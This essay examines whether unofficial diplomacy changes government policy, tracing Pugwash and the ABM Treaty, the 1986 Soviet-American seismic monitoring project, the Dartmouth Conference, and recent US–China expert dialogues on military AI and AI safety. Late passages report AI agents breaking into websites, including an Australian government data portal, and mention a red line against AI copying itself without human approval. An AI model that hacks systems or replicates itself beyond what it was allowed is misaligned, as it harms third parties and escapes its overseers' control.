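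Studies of many cases can include failures and conflicts in which nobody held a workshop. One such study is Tobias Böhmelt's 2010 statistical analysis, *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, which distinguishes official diplomacy, unofficial meetings and mixed forms. Comparing many conflicts can show whether settlements are more common after one kind of intervention than another, which neither Kelman nor Saunders could learn from his own projects.

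But different kinds of third party tend to work on different conflicts, as the mediators did in the historical crises that Beardsley and colleagues analysed. In an invented set of 200 conflicts, half have leaders who are ready to negotiate, and 60% of these end in a settlement whatever outsiders do. In the other half, the leaders refuse to talk, and only 10% end in a settlement. Academics hold workshops mainly where official talks are impossible, so they work on 80 of the hard conflicts and 20 of the easy ones. Diplomats work on the rest.

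Settlements would then follow 20 of the 100 workshops and 50 of the 100 official efforts. Diplomats would appear two and a half times as successful as academics, though neither had any effect. If academics had instead worked mainly where leaders were already willing to send influential people to meet the enemy, workshops would have looked just as misleadingly successful. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing conflicts that were similar beforehand, for instance in how long the fighting had lasted and whether the leaders were already in contact. But leaders' private willingness to settle, which may matter most, is hard to measure.

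Evaluating a workshop with settlement statistics also means judging it by whether peace followed, the test that Kelman rejected. A database that records only whether an intervention was official or unofficial would not distinguish a workshop run by a skilled facilitator from one run by a poor facilitator, or from a meeting with no facilitator.

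## Tracing Soviet and American scientists' ideas into arms control

The best-known claim that unofficial talks changed a superpower's policy concerns missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each country from defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles. Each could protect its capital and one missile field, but from 1974 it had to choose between them. When American scientists first argued for such limits in the early 1960s, leading Soviet scientists were sceptical. According to the claim, the Americans persuaded them in unofficial meetings, and the Soviet scientists then persuaded their own leaders.

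### Why a shield could be dangerous

The Americans thought missile defences would be futile because an attacker could defeat them fairly cheaply, for instance with lightweight decoys. They also thought that even a fairly effective defence could make both countries less safe.

Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the victim's. The victim could still fire back 200, which should be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker has a missile shield that can shoot down 150 warheads, only 50 will arrive. The obvious remedy is for the victim to build up to 1,750 warheads, so that 350 survive the attack and 200 get through. One country's shield therefore gives the other a reason to enlarge its arsenal. It also makes striking first more tempting in a crisis, because the shield would face 200 warheads after a successful surprise attack but as many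 as 1,000 if the other country fired first.

This reasoning was unfamiliar in Moscow. Rani points out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. Officers who planned to do that had little reason to object to a missile defence that favours the side that strikes first.

### From Pugwash to the Kremlin

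The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. Kraft and Sachse (2020) describe them as an attempt to bring together senior scientists from both blocs and from the non-aligned countries. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, so it controlled who could attend and monitored what they said.

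Some of the Americans also wanted bilateral meetings with the Soviet scientists. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, chaired an offshoot called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, which the Ford Foundation paid for. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's archive, the two sides first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They talked off the record, and anti-missile systems were on the agenda.

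Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* makes the fullest case that these contacts mattered, drawing on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. Rani checked his argument step by step. The best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation. He seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. The June session in Cambridge took place during this period.

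The Americans had reason to believe their own persuasion had worked, but a Soviet source supports their account. In 1983, after President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for a space-based missile shield, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether its members had changed their minds about missile defences. Von Hippel (2013), who chaired the federation at the time, writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the committee recalled how American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the 1960s that such defences were futile and counterproductive. The committee wanted the Americans' help and may have been generous in crediting them, but scientists don't often volunteer that foreigners had to correct them.

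Rani calls the evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds "strong". That seems fair for one man but too generous for the rest, because she infers from his change of mind that others probably followed. Few records of what Soviet scientists privately thought have survived.

Some Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defences without going to Pugwash, by reading American articles and thinking about the technology. One was the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who criticised missile defences in a famous 1968 essay. These people are the closest this case has to a comparison group. Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent, and Rani adds that American articles discussed American interests, whereas a trusted colleague could explain over several meetings why limits would suit the Soviet Union too. Both points are plausible, but if reading persuaded Sakharov, it might have persuaded others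 within a few years.

The next step, from the scientists to the leaders, is harder to trace. In *Arms control physics* (1989), von Hippel names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the two who helped persuade their government. Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, also credited both men. In *The impact of Pugwash*, an interview in Peace Magazine, Metta Spencer observes that Sakharov's memoirs give no sign that he knew he had such allies. This is only weak evidence against Rotblat's account, because scientists who lobbied quietly would not have told a man who was becoming a dissident.

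There is good evidence that the scientists had the opportunity to influence arms control. When the study group met in Moscow in December 1967, the observers included a first deputy defence minister, a general responsible for arms control, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*. One Soviet participant, Aleksandr Shchukin, was a deputy chief of the commission that ran the arms industry and later joined the delegation that negotiated the treaty. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, who later directed the negotiations for President Richard Nixon. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part in these talks, recalls in the Federation of American Scientists' *Sid Drell's Contributions to Arms Control and Strategic Stability* (2019) that Soviet "minders" reported on the meetings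 to the top of their government, and that Doty's group met the national security adviser and the secretary of state beforehand.

Little is known about what the scientists told their leaders. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994) summarises an interview in which Evangelista said the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. But he found a memorandum that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy's leadership in September 1972, and he quotes it in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash meetings let well-informed people brief the responsible government bodies unofficially. He also listed six treaties that had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and bans on biological weapons and on nuclear arms on the seabed.

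The memorandum is a Soviet document from the year of the treaty, so faulty memory is not a concern. But its author ran the Soviet side of Pugwash and was reporting to his superiors on what it had achieved in 15 years. He credited the conferences with six treaties, so he probably did not assess their role in each one carefully.

The dates roughly indicate how quickly the scientists could have influenced Soviet policy. In June 1967, some three years after the head of the Pugwash delegation began to change his mind, the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, told President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, that missile defences were weapons that save lives. Whatever Soviet scientists had told him by then had not persuaded him otherwise. His government agreed to arms talks the following year, and during them it proposed extensive limits on missile defences. Moscow therefore changed its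 position while the scientists were still pressing their case, but much else was changing too.

### Other reasons to sign

The Soviet Union could have wanted the treaty to save money. Evangelista lists the cost of the arms race and real fear of nuclear war among the influences on Soviet policy. But a government that only wanted to save money should have been just as keen to limit offensive missiles, and Rani notes that the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. Cost explains the treaty better if Soviet leaders thought defences were particularly bad value.

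They might have thought so because the defences didn't work. Existing Soviet projects had failed, and internal reviews were discouraging. If every technical adviser was pessimistic, the leaders could give up a useless weapon and gain an agreement they badly wanted without accepting the argument about stability. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that many in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology. If Evangelista is right, the scientists' warnings would have mattered a great deal.

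These two explanations partly overlap. In their 1983 letter, the scientists recalled American physicists arguing that defences were futile as well as dangerous. If Soviet advisers doubted the technology partly because Americans had explained to them how decoys would defeat it, then the meetings helped produce their pessimism. Rani treats technical pessimism as a rival explanation to the scientists' influence, but that would be right only if the pessimism came from failed Soviet tests.

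The American missile defence programme is another plausible explanation. The United States announced in September 1967 that it would build a limited system, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear losing a race against American electronics. This explanation fits the dates better than cost does. Soviet leaders would only have needed to see the danger in American defences, not in their own. But if they feared that those defences would weaken their power to retaliate, they had accepted half of the scientists' argument.

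Finally, American officials explained the dangers of missile defence directly to the Soviet government at Glassboro and later at the negotiating table, so Soviet leaders would have heard the argument even if no scientist had travelled abroad. The Soviet government eventually used the same reasoning in public and in private talks with American officials. Evangelista takes this as a sign that someone had taught Soviet leaders the reasoning. Rani replies that they may have used the Americans' language to make a deal easier, as negotiators often do.

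Rani still concludes that the case shows how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best, but her own estimates support a more cautious reading. Suppose there is an even chance that Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology. If they did, a generous estimate is a 60% chance that the scientists, rather than American officials, were the deciding influence. Together, these give a 30% chance that the scientists changed the Soviet position. That would be a remarkable achievement for a few dozen professors, but most people who credit Pugwash with the treaty are making a stronger claim.

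Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives the experts a large role but puts less weight on their meetings. He traces the idea of nuclear arms control to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share both knowledge and a view of what policy should achieve. The American specialists worked out the theory, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. It spread through Pugwash and the Doty group, but also through official proposals, summit meetings, congressional hearings, newspapers and books.

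*Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) quotes two details from Adler. The Russian word *kontrol* means inspection, so Soviet experts first took "arms control" to mean letting foreigners look at their weapons without reducing any. Andrei Kokoshin, who became Russia's first deputy defence minister in the 1990s, said of the ABM talks that the Americans had more ideas about arms control and "we borrowed some of them". Kokoshin was in his twenties during the talks, so he was probably repeating what older colleagues had told him. His remark supports Adler's claim that the ideas came from Americans, the least disputed part of the story, but it doesn't show whether they reached Soviet experts through a conference or a newspaper.

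Neither Evangelista nor Adler provides much evidence about facilitators. Pugwash came closest to having a third party, since an international committee of scientists organised it and people from many countries attended. But Evangelista's evidence suggests that the conferences were not enough without the extra informal meetings. Doty chaired the American side of the bilateral group and Millionshchikov the Soviet side. The Americans also arrived with a conclusion to argue for, whereas Kelman's facilitators take no position. If the meetings changed Soviet minds, it was because people the listeners had come to trust made a good argument.

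### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

A project from 1986 is much easier to trace, because nearly every step involved a signed document, a vote or a piece of equipment. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, arguing partly that nobody could verify that the Soviets weren't testing underground. Opponents of a test ban claimed that an explosion in a huge cavern could produce a seismic signal 300 times weaker than normal.

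*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes what followed. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev, suggested that private organisations should monitor the test sites. Frank von Hippel offered to look for Western groups that might help, and the following April he proposed inviting them to a workshop.

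The two men held it in Moscow in May 1986. Three Western groups came, but only the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, was free to act. The US Geological Survey needed the Reagan administration's permission, and an international association of parliamentarians would proceed only if the United States stopped testing too. The council's physicist Thomas Cochran proposed jointly run seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov consulted his colleagues and sought official approval over the weekend, then signed an agreement with the council's chairman. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July.

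The speed may have been essential. In his 2013 article, von Hippel says that Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, where many members disliked letting Americans in while the United States admitted nobody in return. When Gorbachev asked afterwards whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Velikhov is the only source for this story. It is also slightly hard to reconcile with the approval he had sought in May, though a lower-ranking official, or Gorbachev himself, could have agreed before the Politburo discussed it.

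Even careful participants get details wrong. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a seismic recording from 1979 to prove that instruments in Norway could pick up a very small explosion in Kazakhstan. His 2013 article describes the explosion as chemical, but the 2026 account calls it a nuclear test. That difference matters to anyone trying to verify a test ban. But the parts of the story that matter here don't rely on anyone's memory, because the agreement, the photographs and the stations exist.

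We can therefore be fairly confident that the workshop produced the project. Some version of it might have happened anyway, because Velikhov had already proposed monitoring, Cochran had been developing a similar plan independently, and a seismologist working for the parliamentarians had designed a network of stations. But without the workshop, the project would probably have started later, and the Politburo might have stopped it.

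It is much less clear that anyone at the workshop changed their mind. Everyone there already wanted a test ban, or at least a way to verify one. They needed each other's permissions, money and equipment, and the meeting brought a Soviet insider together with Americans who could act without their government. In the retired Israeli general's terms, the participants gained a new policy option but did not change their beliefs.

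The people whose thinking might have changed were in Washington. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The House passed it in August 1986, a month after the seismologists reached Kazakhstan. The first station gave supporters a convincing reply to the claim that verification was impossible. But members also had to consider Gorbachev's own moratorium and a popular movement against nuclear weapons that had drawn about a million people to Central Park in 1982. Nobody seems to have asked members whether the seismometers affected their votes.

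The Senate took another six years, and President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending tests in October 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had not exploded a nuclear weapon for two years. Those events explain the timing far better than the three seismic stations do. The law also directed the government to seek a worldwide ban, and negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, though it is still not in force. The project may have helped by removing an objection early, but its connection to events after July 1986 weakens at each step.

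Again, no third party ran the discussion. Velikhov and von Hippel, one from each side, organised the workshop together, and both wanted the same result.

### One meeting or many

Von Hippel had been visiting Velikhov's committee since 1983, and Velikhov had often visited Princeton, von Hippel's university, for nuclear fusion research, so the success of the Moscow workshop may not be due to that meeting alone. People who trust each other can reach agreements in a weekend that strangers could not. Jeremy Stone, the director of von Hippel's federation, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for limits on missile defence.

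Stone returned in April 1985 with a different argument. The Soviets were refusing deep cuts in missiles unless Reagan restricted his space-based shield. Stone told them to agree to the cuts first, because Congress would lose interest in a shield once the missiles began to disappear. Gorbachev separated the two issues in 1987, after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended it and Sakharov said publicly that the shield would collapse by itself. Stone had made his suggestion nearly two years earlier, but Congress had since been cutting back the programme, so Yakovlev could have reached the same conclusion by reading the news. Repeated contact gives an argument more chances to be heard, but people may also change their minds because of events during that time.

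The Dartmouth Conference, with its American and Soviet co-chairs, is the longest test of repeated contact. Participants met 145 times in 60 years. Witherspoon and colleagues call it a "gold standard" for unofficial talks between superpowers. They think it succeeded because participants briefed officials before and after each meeting, got to know each other well, discussed the whole relationship between the two countries, and kept meeting during crises, and because the American side took no government money. Most of this comes from two sources that knew Dartmouth well but had reason to be proud of it, a history by the American foundation that paid for the meetings and an interview with Philip Stewart, the conference's executive director from 1972 to 1990.

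The most dramatic claim concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which broke out while participants were meeting in Andover, Massachusetts. One of them suggested that the United States offer to remove its missiles from Turkey. Stewart, who took up his post ten years later, says the idea went to the White House through the Vatican, and he thinks it gave President John F. Kennedy a "nudge". Kennedy did secretly promise to withdraw the missiles. But he and his advisers had been discussing such a trade for days, a leading American columnist proposed it in print, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then demanded it. Like the joint patrols, the idea was so obvious that its adoption is weak evidence of where it came from.

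Norman Cousins, the journalist who founded the Dartmouth Conference, has a better claim to have influenced arms control. Kennedy used him as a messenger to Khrushchev in 1963 because the conference had given him access in Moscow. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev believed that the Americans had agreed to three inspections a year under a test ban and had then demanded more. Cousins persuaded him that Kennedy was sincere, and both leaders agreed to start again. That summer their governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. It required no inspections, so Cousins had not settled the dispute he was sent to discuss, but he may have helped keep the talks going. He was also carrying messages for one government rather than facilitating a discussion between the two.

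One easily documented advantage of recurring meetings is that they can continue when governments cut off contact. The Dartmouth meetings continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and the US government cut off most contact. A one-off workshop cannot provide this continuity, because its organisers would have to recruit people and win their trust when both are hardest. But the American organisers of the Beijing and Hawaii meetings relied on the US defence department for money, and that series ended when relations worsened.

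Long-running meetings also had drawbacks, however. Soviet participants often used sessions to recite their government's complaints, until the organisers confined this to the first hour. For seven years from 1977, the Soviet leadership also refused to let one Dartmouth task force meet unless officials supervised it directly. A long series of meetings gives a government time to learn how useful they are and a reason to control them.

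The scientists' experience supports Evangelista's point that one conference was not enough to win over the Soviet sceptics of 1964. These cases do not establish the broader claim that long series of meetings change minds more often than single workshops, because organisers find it easier to keep a series going when its participants are well connected and both governments see some use in it.

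## What is known about the effects of AI dialogues between rival states

Historians of the missile defence talks have archives, memoirs and half a century of hindsight. American and Chinese experts have been discussing military AI unofficially only since about 2018, and most records of their meetings are still private. Outsiders have to rely on the dialogues' publications, what participants choose to say about the meetings, and the two governments' later actions.

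Two series of dialogues illustrate the extent of that evidence. In one, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing bring together experts on AI and national security. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, prominent computer scientists discuss how to keep advanced AI under human control.

### Two teams and their war games

At a public event in January 2025, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, described how the first series began (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Brookings suggested a dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence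 in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met in third countries, or online during the pandemic.

Xiao counts nearly 30 experts on the Chinese side and more than 20 on the American side, though not all attend every round. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon until 2023, has led the American team. Private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, whereas the Pentagon had paid for the nuclear dialogues in Beijing and Hawaii.

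In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, April 2024), Kahl and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass named the two institutions and the funders but no outside facilitator. This appears to be another co-hosted dialogue in which participants did much of a facilitator's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American participant from the Hoover Institution, designed many of the exercises. She began with simple hypothetical cases and later ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team and dealt with an accident involving AI. She wrote the cases so that either country could have made the mistake. Sometimes the Chinese side supplied the scenario, and she found that the two sides' choices showed what each feared most.

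Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, also credits private dinners, memos the teams exchanged before the early rounds, and a decision to publish nothing for the first few years. Any of these may have helped, but his account can't show which did.

### Two glossaries, not one

The best-known product of the dialogue is a glossary of AI terms, which Brookings published in August 2024 and expanded by nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The two sides did not agree on the definitions, although China Daily called it a "shared glossary". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American experts' definitions, and the Chinese experts published their own. Hass and Kahl explain that the teams compared the definitions their governments already used and did not look for common ones. At the round in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20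 terms related to risk, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The American entries provide little evidence of what anyone learned, because many of them predate the discussions. The definition of artificial intelligence comes from a 2018 Pentagon strategy, written the year before the dialogue began, and the definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a Pentagon directive.

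Even identical definitions would not show that anyone had changed their beliefs. In the American glossary, an existential risk is anything that could permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. The forecasters in the AI project meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover, which is much worse. If one expert puts the risk from AI at 40% and another at 2%, they may discover that they had different events in mind, which is useful to know. But they could also both adopt the glossary's definition and still estimate 40% and 2%.

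Comparing definitions can still teach people something about the other side. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the aim was to find out why the definitions differed. For example, the American entry on "meaningful human control" requires people to make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and to be properly trained on a weapon that has been tested. A Chinese officer who had thought it was enough for a human to press a button would learn that the American definition requires more. The published entry doesn't show whether any Chinese participant had held that view.

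Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, gives some evidence that this kind of learning happens. He told DefenseScoop that Americans and Chinese had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). The article doesn't name the organisers of the series he attended, so his account may concern a different dialogue.

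### What participants say they learned

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said at the 2025 event that the war games had given him a better sense of how a conflict involving AI might unfold. He said AI could supply better information faster but could also create uncertainty that led to escalation. His claim is fairly credible because it is modest, specific and about his own thinking. But he was speaking at an event run by one of the dialogue's hosts, and he could have learned much of this from reading.

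Meserole feared that each country would neglect safety if it believed the other didn't understand how AI systems fail, so the early memos set out each side's understanding of those failures. He says this removed one reason to rush and helped participants argue against people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. Researchers could test whether the memos improved understanding by asking readers what had surprised them. To show that the memos also slowed anyone down, Meserole would need to identify a decision or an official they influenced.

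The most detailed account of changed thinking comes from an anonymous former American official in the series that DefenseScoop describes. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused an imaginary country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had previously wanted to discuss general principles.

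The Chinese participants' thinking may have changed, but this is an American official's account of what they thought. They might have understood the problem all along and preferred to discuss principles because details would reveal more about their weapons. The same official remembers a Chinese participant proposing a "75% safety level" and asking whether the cost would be "one dead American". The Americans weren't sure whether he was joking, so it can be hard to tell what the other side means even in person.

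After 11 rounds, the two sides still differed on the important question of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Hass thought his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about it than the Americans. Dong agreed that there was a gap, and suggested that Chinese researchers see intelligence as something people build up endlessly through experience and are more interested in practical uses. The organisers were not asking everyone to agree, so this gap doesn't make the dialogue a failure, but it is a reason not to treat the participants' enthusiasm for the meetings as evidence that their views moved closer together.

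Xiao thinks the dialogue achieved its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, though poor relations between the governments limited its progress. She and Kahl help to run it, so Rouhana's warning about organisers applies to both. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate, is more critical in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Li argues that the Americans who attend such dialogues and those who brief Congress are largely separate groups, and that there is no process for getting the glossary into official technical standards.

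The essay is not an evaluation, and it isn't always accurate. For example, it praises the glossary's definition of "frontier model", a term the American glossary doesn't define. Kahl is also hard to describe as an outsider. The Americans in DefenseScoop's article met Pentagon officials before their session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Some participants can clearly reach officials, but that doesn't show the officials used what they heard.

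### Scientists who were already worried

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023. Li places the first session at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, while Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places it at Bletchley Park. Ditchley is more likely because the organisers call the session IDAIS-Oxford. Later sessions took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025, and in London. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

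FAR.AI, an American research organisation, developed the first session with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, according to its *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide and McGurk later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series and became independent of FAR.AI in late 2024. The forum hosted the Shanghai session with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Yao, one of the leading participants, is also the institute's dean. A list of hosts doesn't show who chairs the discussions or drafts the statements, so it gives little idea of what a facilitator contributes.

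The dialogues mainly produce joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, leading American and Chinese scientists agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people to develop weapons of mass destruction. Judging by two signatories' records, this agreement does not seem to reflect a change of mind.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The same month he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yao had signed the Oxford statement five months before the Beijing one, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's list of participants. Both men then signed the Venice statement and attended the Shanghai session. Their public positions were consistent before and after Beijing, so their signatures there aren't evidence that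 the meeting made them worried about AI.

Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people because language models were progressing rapidly, but he said so in the spring of 2023, before the first dialogue. If another participant changed their mind later, that progress might be the reason rather than the dialogues. To judge whether the dialogues changed Yao's views, a researcher would need to look at what he said before October 2023. The most informative signatory would be someone who had publicly dismissed these risks and then attended a session.

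The Beijing meeting may still have changed how the participants thought about policy. A scientist can worry about AI for years without concluding that governments should prohibit AI systems from copying themselves. If the participants reached that conclusion at the meeting, they gained a policy option, as the seismologists did in Moscow in 1986, without changing their beliefs about the danger.

Some of the agreement may have existed before anyone met. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), whose first author worked at the Safe AI Forum, looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. If researchers can find overlap by reading, a joint statement may only confirm it. That confirmation can be useful to governments that distrust each other's documents, but it doesn't show that the dialogue changed anyone's mind.

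### Interest without trust

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (July 2026), Hass discussed the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with David Edelman, another American participant. Edelman said that the dialogue rested on mutual interest. The two governments did not trust each other, but both feared that AI could lead them into a war that neither wanted.

Edelman's remark is compatible with Meserole's statement that dinners and private conversation built "high trust", because Edelman was talking about governments and Meserole about the people in the room. A Chinese scholar can trust Meserole not to quote him without trusting the Pentagon.

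Mutual interest also only partly explains why the dialogue continued. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the two governments held no official talks on AI, though they presumably had much the same interest in avoiding an accidental war. The unofficial meetings continued. They were privately funded, and either government could disown whatever the experts said, which Edelman considers one of the main advantages of such talks. Mutual interest probably helped to keep the dialogue going, but among people who could meet with little expense or political risk. We would also mostly hear this explanation from people whose dialogues survived.

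Hass added that progress had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. The glossary's first edition took almost five years to appear and nine more terms followed within seven months, which fits this description. But the teams deliberately published nothing at first, so publication dates are weak evidence of what happened in the meetings.

Hass doesn't identify the successful meetings or explain how he recognised them. His description is plausible, but like Rouhana's "latency effect", it can be used to excuse any fruitless meeting. A funder deciding whether to pay for another round couldn't use it to tell whether the dialogue was in a slow period or would never produce results.

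American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". The two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Weeks earlier, Hass and Kahl had written that the unofficial dialogue was meant partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. At least nine rounds of that dialogue had not brought the governments to agree on an agenda.

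The experts may have offered good advice that the officials ignored or never received. In that case, the experts may still have learned from the dialogue, but the officials' failure to use their advice would count against the claim that it had prepared the governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the channel's failure to last mainly to its being staffed by generalist diplomats and White House officials who had neither technical expertise in advanced AI models nor authority over them.

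### Who put humans in charge of nuclear weapons?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's analysts called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue plausibly contributed. In their April 2024 article, published seven months before the summit, Hass and Kahl reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding on exactly this point. At the 2025 event, Kahl said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped fund the dialogue, went further, attributing the progress to the glossary's publication. This is unlikely, because the experts had reported their agreement four months before the glossary came out.

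The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review had committed the United States to human control of nuclear decisions in October 2022, when Kahl was in charge of Pentagon policy. Biden's government therefore didn't need to get the idea from a workshop, and the principle may have passed from the government into the dialogue, as formal proposals sometimes did in the Middle East. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

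The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, attributes China's agreement to the statement to the official talks in Geneva, but offers no more evidence for this than Forrest does for the glossary. Chinese leaders may also have decided, independently of the talks, that they would give up nothing by agreeing, since the statement required no inspections and few leaders want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

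The unofficial dialogue could have helped by letting Chinese experts tell their government what the Americans meant by human control and how little they were asking for. The anonymous official in DefenseScoop's article describes a similar influence on an earlier summit, the November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi. The official thinks AI would probably not have been on the agenda if unofficial talks had not made officials comfortable with the subject. This is possible, but the official took part in those talks, and ChatGPT had made AI hard for any government to ignore.

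The statement is only weak evidence that the dialogue helped, because the Americans already held the view and the Chinese had little reason to refuse. Process tracing would require more distinctive evidence, such as a Chinese briefing paper that cited the experts' discussions. Agreement among experts is not enough either, as the Chinese nuclear experts apparently found.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are even harder to connect with the Lima statement, because their Beijing red lines concern what AI systems should not do or help people do, and do not address who may order a nuclear strike.

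### How official talks resumed

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to the Asia Society, the agreement grew out of trade negotiations that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September that the first discussion also took place within the trade talks.

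This route is some evidence that the unofficial dialogues did not play a large role. Their American participants had mostly worked on defence, diplomacy and technology, while the Treasury was not traditionally important in AI policy. The participants might still have advised Bessent or helped to persuade the Chinese side, but trade negotiators were already meeting regularly and could easily have added AI to their agenda without that help.

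Advances in AI gave both governments another reason to talk. During Trump's visit, a prominent Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Either government could have concluded from the news that the risks were a reason to talk.

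Xi and Trump agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By then, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into websites. One target was an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If such an agent attacked a Chinese power station, Beijing would need a quick way to find out whether Washington had ordered the attack. These incidents are a strong explanation for the new channel, but not for the agreement in May, because they came to light from July onwards.

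In the same week, just before the May summit, Xiao and Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, each proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents. The idea is also an obvious one, given that Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. The match with Xiao's proposal is therefore weak evidence that the idea came from the dialogue.

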